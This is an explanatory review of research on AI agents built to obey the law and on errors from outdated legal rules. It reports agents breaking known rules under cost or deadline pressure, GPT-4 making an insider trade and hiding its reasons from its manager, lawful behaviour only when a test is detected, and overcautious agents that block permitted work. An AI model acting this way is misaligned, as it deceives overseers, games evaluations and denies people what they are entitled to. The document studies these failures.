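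*Deterministic Legal Agents*, de Martim's specification for such a system, explains why the model should not write its own database queries. A query can run without an error but omit the condition that excludes repealed versions, and nobody would notice. With fixed operations, the system can reject an invalid request and log each step, so a lawyer can see which version it chose. The model can still pick the wrong provision, skip a necessary step or misreport the result.

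Legal experts have to do considerable work to fit each country's statutes into the database, check the result and update it after every amendment or relevant ruling. They have to repeat much of this work for each legal system because drafting habits and the effects of official acts differ. The system would also give no answer to some questions for which an ordinary search could at least return a possible answer. It would not settle disputed facts or determine how a vague standard applies to them. If a later law conflicts with an earlier one without expressly repealing it, the system should flag the conflict for a person to review.

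De Martim accepts these drawbacks because he expects such systems to fail by reporting that they have no answer, whereas a language model gives a fluent but wrong one. This is plausible when a question falls outside the database's coverage, but much less so when an amendment is missing. If nobody has entered the change of 1 July, statesAt returns the 50 kg version for the July licensee, with a log of sources that shows no problem. A lookup in the incomplete RFC record fails in the same way, catching none of the 24 citations whose entries were missing. De Martim does acknowledge that the guarantees hold only if the database is correct and complete, and that a wrong answer with a clean log would point to a fault in the database.

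De Martim also hasn't tested the design against the alternatives. The critique reports no comparison of systems, and he describes the specification as an architecture, not a benchmark. He cites his earlier work as proof that someone can build a system on all four principles, but that doesn't show that the system gives better answers. The French tax search did very well with only dated articles and a date filter, but none of its questions depended on a chain of amendments or a change in interpretation, where de Martim's database should do better. A fair comparison would test both systems on such questions, with some amendments missing from the records.

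## AI agents instructed to obey the law

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, such as ordering supplies or building a website. Several legal scholars want developers to build agents that obey the law. A lawyer who looks up a section in a database that lacks the latest amendment can still notice the mistake before advising a client, but an agent may act before anyone notices it. Researchers have tested whether agents follow a rule they are given, but rarely whether agents detect that the rule has changed.

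### The proposal

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse to break important laws even when the people they work for order them to. The agents would have legal duties of their own. Punishment alone is a weak safeguard because agents don't fear prison, and immunity rules often protect the officials who direct them. In one of the paper's scenarios, a president orders a team of military agents to assassinate a rival candidate. A soldier would have a duty to disobey that order, but an agent built only for loyalty would carry it out.

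O'Keefe and colleagues consider future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They expect such agents to find the applicable laws, track changes to them and consult lawyers in hard cases. Asking a lawyer about every legal question would make the agents too slow. In the 2023 LegalBench results they cite, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but models recalled the rules themselves correctly only 59.2% of the time.

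Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey the wider field, which they call legal alignment. They see law as a minimum standard for AI systems and cite two advantages: it comes from public institutions rather than a company's internal document, and legislatures keep it up to date, so the standard changes "automatically". But when the legislature cuts the storage limit from 50 kg to 30 kg, the old figure stays in an agent's memory or instructions until someone replaces it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and note that both the legal material and the tests of compliance will need regular updates.

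Developers' existing rules on legality are very general. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, includes the rule "Comply with applicable laws" and bars models from "directly taking illegal actions". Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude included an instruction to prefer responses with the least connection to illegal activity, and drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues report that the 2026 revision no longer incorporates such texts but gives more guidance on conflicts between values. A model instructed to follow "applicable" law must still work out which version of the law applies.

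### Objections

Legislatures write many rules on the assumption that enforcement will be patchy. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe the concern that if agents complied automatically, rarely enforced rules, such as parts of data protection law, would have effects that lawmakers never intended. According to the original proposal, agents should probably not follow every law perfectly, and obeying the law against murder matters far more than obeying the law against jaywalking. Unjust laws are harder to deal with. Kolt and colleagues would want an agent to disobey a law that supports slavery or genocide, but they warn that agents free to choose which laws to obey could erode the rule of law.

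In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts that it is easier to align AI with law than with human values. An agent that follows only the letter of the law will look for loopholes, while one that follows its spirit has to make the moral judgements that instructing it to obey the law was meant to avoid. This problem is serious for a duty to act "reasonably", but much less serious for a limit of 30 kg. Hernandez Delgado also warns that an agent may have learned to behave lawfully only when it detects a test.

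Even a short rule can lead to surprising conduct. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 that it controlled a lift and had to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids letting a human come to harm. During an imaginary epidemic, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe. In an experiment with 5,000 scenarios based on real chatbot conversations, clearer rules and fixed methods of interpretation made the judgements of several models more consistent. Consistent judgements can still be wrong, for example if all the models remember the 50 kg limit.

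### When the agent knows the rule

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company. The assistant's instructions stressed low cost and prompt delivery. The prompt also included a note that a state regulation "now requires purchases over $1k to use ISO 14001 certified vendors". ISO 14001 is a standard for environmental management. An employee then asked for toner cartridges. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The researchers ran each combination of conditions 25 times per model.

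With this wording and no mention of a fine, ten of the twelve models always chose a certified vendor. Some did so less often when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%. The fine equals the extra cost of the certified vendor, so breaking the rule is cheaper on average if there is any chance of escaping the fine. When the prompt described an audit as likely and the fine as $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%. Its prompt included the same rule each time, so ignorance of the rule can't explain the drop.

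The paper's main result, compliance of 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model, is weaker evidence about lawbreaking. In a third of the conditions behind it, the model was told that the rule was not mandatory. Another third used a neutral sentence about "an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1k". As printed in the paper, that sentence does not mention certification, so a model that chose the cheap vendor may not have had enough information to recognize that it was breaking a rule.

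Okamoto and colleagues also tested an instruction that the assistant "must follow all applicable laws and regulations regardless of user request". Employees pressured the assistant in nine ways, such as claiming a manager's permission or citing a tight budget. When the prompt mentioned no fine or a small one, the instruction raised average compliance under pressure by 76 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast and 54 for Gemini 3 Flash, but by only 9 for Mistral Small and 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash.

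Models resisted deadlines less than any other kind of pressure. With the neutral sentence, a small fine and an urgent request, no model chose a certified vendor more than 9% of the time. The instruction to obey the law raised Qwen 3.5 Flash's rate to 100%, but no other model exceeded 45% and three stayed at 0%. These figures don't show how often a deadline would override a clearly worded rule.

Okamoto and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which GPT-4, acting as a share trader under pressure to perform, made an illegal insider trade and hid its reasons from its manager. Strong prohibitions in the prompt reduced this behaviour without eliminating it. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents for a broader range of misconduct. In its legal-sector scenarios that threatened the agent's goal, most model families had high rates of misconduct, but GPT-5.5 and Claude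 Sonnet 4.6 did not. No published test of whether agents obey the law appears to cover the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 families.

### When the agent doesn't check or doesn't know

An agent can know a rule and still break it by failing to check the facts. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested agents running on 11 models by having them choose pictures for web pages, merchandise and pitch decks. The collection contained 100 public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service and 100 similar copyrighted stock photographs. An agent could tell them apart only by opening the information stored with each file.

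When given a neutral request, the agents chose copyrighted pictures about as often as people without legal training. A reminder to respect copyright reduced the agents' violations, but they still committed substantially more than people given the same reminder. Time pressure and some user preferences increased violations by open-weight models. A purchasing agent could fail in the same way if it knew the Storage Act but never checked the date of the warehouse's licence or how much stock was already there.

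*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents are more likely to act lawfully when given the text of the law. It gave seven models ordinary workplace requests that an agent could carry out lawfully or unlawfully, in six areas including data protection and consumer law. A program checked the settings each model chose for its tools. The share of lawful results ranged from 38.1% for Qwen3 14B to 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding the relevant EU articles to Gemini's prompt, with an instruction to comply, made almost no difference.

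If Gemini had broken the law mainly because it didn't know the wording, the text should have helped. Perhaps it failed to connect the articles with the settings it was choosing, or gave more weight to the user's request. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also excluded any attempt in which the model did not use the expected tool, which left only about 30% of attempts in the worst category. An agent therefore got no credit for stopping to ask a question, even though that might have been the lawful response.

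A better test would also ask the agent what the law requires. If the current limit is 30 kg, an agent that states it correctly and then orders 40 kg knows the rule but doesn't follow it. An agent that states a limit of 50 kg and then orders 40 kg is trying to obey but has the wrong version of the law. Models in the Chinese tests fell between these cases, because they could answer questions about transitional rules but often applied them only after a reminder about timing. None of these agent experiments changed the law between tasks, so they provide little evidence about outdated-version errors.

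### Three ways to supply the law

Suppose an agent buys chemicals for the warehouse licensed in May. The business wants 40 kg of a listed substance in August 2026 and another 40 kg in January 2027, and the warehouse is empty before each order. The transitional provision makes the August order lawful, but the January order would exceed the new limit by 10 kg. The table shows what happens if the agent obeys the law as it knows it.

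| What the agent has | August 2026 | January 2027 | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to obey the Storage Act, and the old text in memory | Orders 40 kg (right, by luck) | Orders 40 kg (breach) | An inspector |
| Section 4, pasted in before the amendment | Orders 40 kg (right, by luck) | Orders 40 kg (breach) | An inspector, or someone who reviews the prompt |
| Amended section 4, pasted in without the transitional provision | Orders 30 kg (needless shortage) | Orders 30 kg (right) | Staff who run short in August |
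| A lookup of section 4 by date | Orders 30 kg (needless shortage) | Orders 30 kg (right) | Staff who run short in August |
| A lookup by date that includes the transitional provision, and the licence date | Orders 40 kg (right) | Orders 30 kg (right) | Nobody needs to |

Naming the law in the instruction takes the least work, but the agent then depends on what its model learned about the law in training. Its behaviour can also change without anyone changing the instruction. If the company switches to a newer model in September, the agent may start ordering 30 kg because that model learned the new limit but not the exception.

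Pasting in the text lets the company control what the agent reads, although models occasionally repeat a remembered version even when the prompt contains a different one. The pasted text also goes out of date. The line "our limit is 50 kg" is correct for this warehouse in August and wrong in January, even if nobody edits the file.

A live lookup gives the agent the current law only if the source is up to date. If the official website is late to add the amendment, an agent that buys for the July licensee in August will break the law. The agent also has to check the law for the right date. For example, it might order 40 kg for the May licensee on 28 December for delivery on 4 January. The transitional limit still applies on the day of the order, but the limit will be 30 kg when the stock arrives.

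An agent that checks the law only before buying would also miss violations caused by stock already in the warehouse. If the 40 kg from August is still there on 1 January, the warehouse is over its limit even though the agent has done nothing that day.

Researchers have tested general instructions and reminders on agents, and Lichkovski and colleagues tested pasted text on one model, but nobody appears to have tested an agent that looks up the law by date. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving agents legal search tools and regularly updated databases for each jurisdiction, but report no trial of them. The German and French results on dated retrieval are a reason to expect improvement, but in those tests the user asked a legal question and supplied a date. An AI purchasing agent that receives a request for chemicals first has to recognise that it raises a legal question.

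### Obeying a rule that does not yet apply

The July 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act shows how an agent could do harm by being too strict. Suppose an employer's agent manages software that ranks job applicants. In June, someone writes in the agent's rule file that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to this software from 2 August, and that the agent must switch the software off if it doesn't meet them by then. The amendment, published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027. An agent still using the June file would switch off non-compliant software on 2 August, sixteen months before the requirements apply.

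Regular checks might not prevent this. An agent that reread the Act on the 15th of every month would find the old date on 15 July and the new one only on 15 August.

A careless correction could cause the opposite error. If someone replaced the entry with "the AI Act has been postponed", the agent might ignore the Act's prohibitions, which already apply. An entry with only "the high-risk requirements do not apply" would become wrong on 2 December 2027.

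### How acting differs from answering

Someone who asks a chatbot about storage limits will read the answer and may question it, but when an agent reaches a legal conclusion during a task, the manager may see only the delivery note. Reading the agent's explanations would help with some errors. Okamoto and colleagues found that in 96% of 6,743 cases in which a model chose an uncertified vendor, the model mentioned the regulation in its explanation, so a reviewer could have spotted most of these. But an agent using an outdated rule would report that 40 kg is within the 50 kg limit of section 4, which would look like proof of compliance.

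If agents at 200 warehouses use the same rule file, an outdated limit affects all the warehouses at once, whereas 200 human managers would probably not all make the same mistake. But a single correction to the file also fixes every warehouse. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a mistaken ruling could do great harm if one judge could change how all law-following agents interpret the law. They suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges should decide such cases first. A wrong entry in a legal database that many agents use could have a similar effect without a court ruling.

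Excessive caution is also an unsafe default for an agent. An agent that acts on a mistaken limit of 30 kg leaves the May licensee short of a chemical it was entitled to keep, and the staff may never learn that a legal mistake was the cause. If a chatbot gave the same wrong limit, the user could still check it.

### Keeping the rules current

One remedy is a rule file that gives the dates and conditions for each limit. The Storage Act would need three entries from July 2026.

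| Licence issued | Date on which the stock is held | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 July 2026 | Up to 31 December 2026 | 50 kg |
| Before 1 July 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | 30 kg |
| On or after 1 July 2026 | Any date | 30 kg |

Each entry should also name its source and the date of the last check. Ordinary software could then block the January order even if the model tried to place it. Tests on tax law support this idea because most models did better when a program applied rules that people had already translated into code. But nobody appears to have tested dated rule files with agents. Someone also still has to enter each amendment.

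Certain events should trigger a new check of the law. For the Storage Act, these would include the end of the transitional period, any new act that mentions the Storage Act or the Materials Act, and a delivery date later than the order date. Hernandez Delgado suggests a new compliance review whenever a developer substantially retrains an agent. No published study has tested any of these proposed triggers.

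The closest evidence comes from Okamoto and colleagues, who had the employee ask, "can you double-check that?" Models kept their choice 80% to 100% of the time when they had chosen a certified vendor, and often corrected themselves when they had not. But double-checking can't correct an outdated rule if the agent only rereads the same file. A second model that checks the agent's work can also miss the outdated rule if its record of amendments is incomplete.

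An agent also needs a way to decide when to stop and ask a person. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting it predict how a court would rule, provided the prediction doesn't assume that the agent will bribe the judge or hide evidence. That might help with vague standards, but a model with the old limit would confidently predict the wrong ruling. The Korean fire-safety test showed that a company can't rely on the model to detect a missing provision either.

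Having software compare the versions might be more reliable. If it is unclear whether the storage limit is 30 kg or 50 kg, an order that brings the stock to 20 kg is lawful under both versions, and one that brings it to 60 kg is unlawful under both. A person needs to decide only when the total would be above 30 kg and no more than 50 kg. In the meantime, the agent could bring the stock up to 30 kg, which is lawful either way. This method is also untested. It would work best for numerical limits, and only if the software had a record that a second version existed.

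### Who is responsible for an outdated rule

If the January order breaks the law, the authorities will probably hold the warehouse company responsible, since a business can't normally excuse a breach by saying it relied on an old copy of a statute. It is less clear whether the company could recover its losses from the agent's developer or the supplier of its legal database. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) gives the example of a founder who leaves a start-up's market research, product design and investor pitch to agents. The agents could do things that would be unlawful if a person did them, but they are not legal persons, and it may be hard to hold the founder liable for what they did without supervision.

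At the workshop, some participants thought that rules like those on employers' liability for their staff would give private companies enough reason to be careful. Others doubted it, because insurers would often pay for the damage. O'Keefe and colleagues report that insurance does not seem to have improved security practices in the similar field of cybersecurity. They also describe a proposal under which a developer would face a lower standard of care the more reasonably its AI system had behaved. An agent that correctly applied a 50 kg limit from the company's own file would probably count as reasonable, while the developer of an agent that ignored a 30 kg limit in its prompt would face a higher standard.

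Hernandez Delgado points to British unit trusts and certain Spanish entities that can hold assets and face claims without being legal persons. An agent could similarly have its own fund to pay for damage. Such a fund would help an injured party, but it would not determine who has to update the agent's rules.

A contract could specify who watches for amendments and how quickly they must enter them. It could also require the agent to record the legal text, dates and facts it used for each order. After a breach, those records would help show whether the database was updated late, the company had kept an old file, or the agent had the correct rule but did not apply it.
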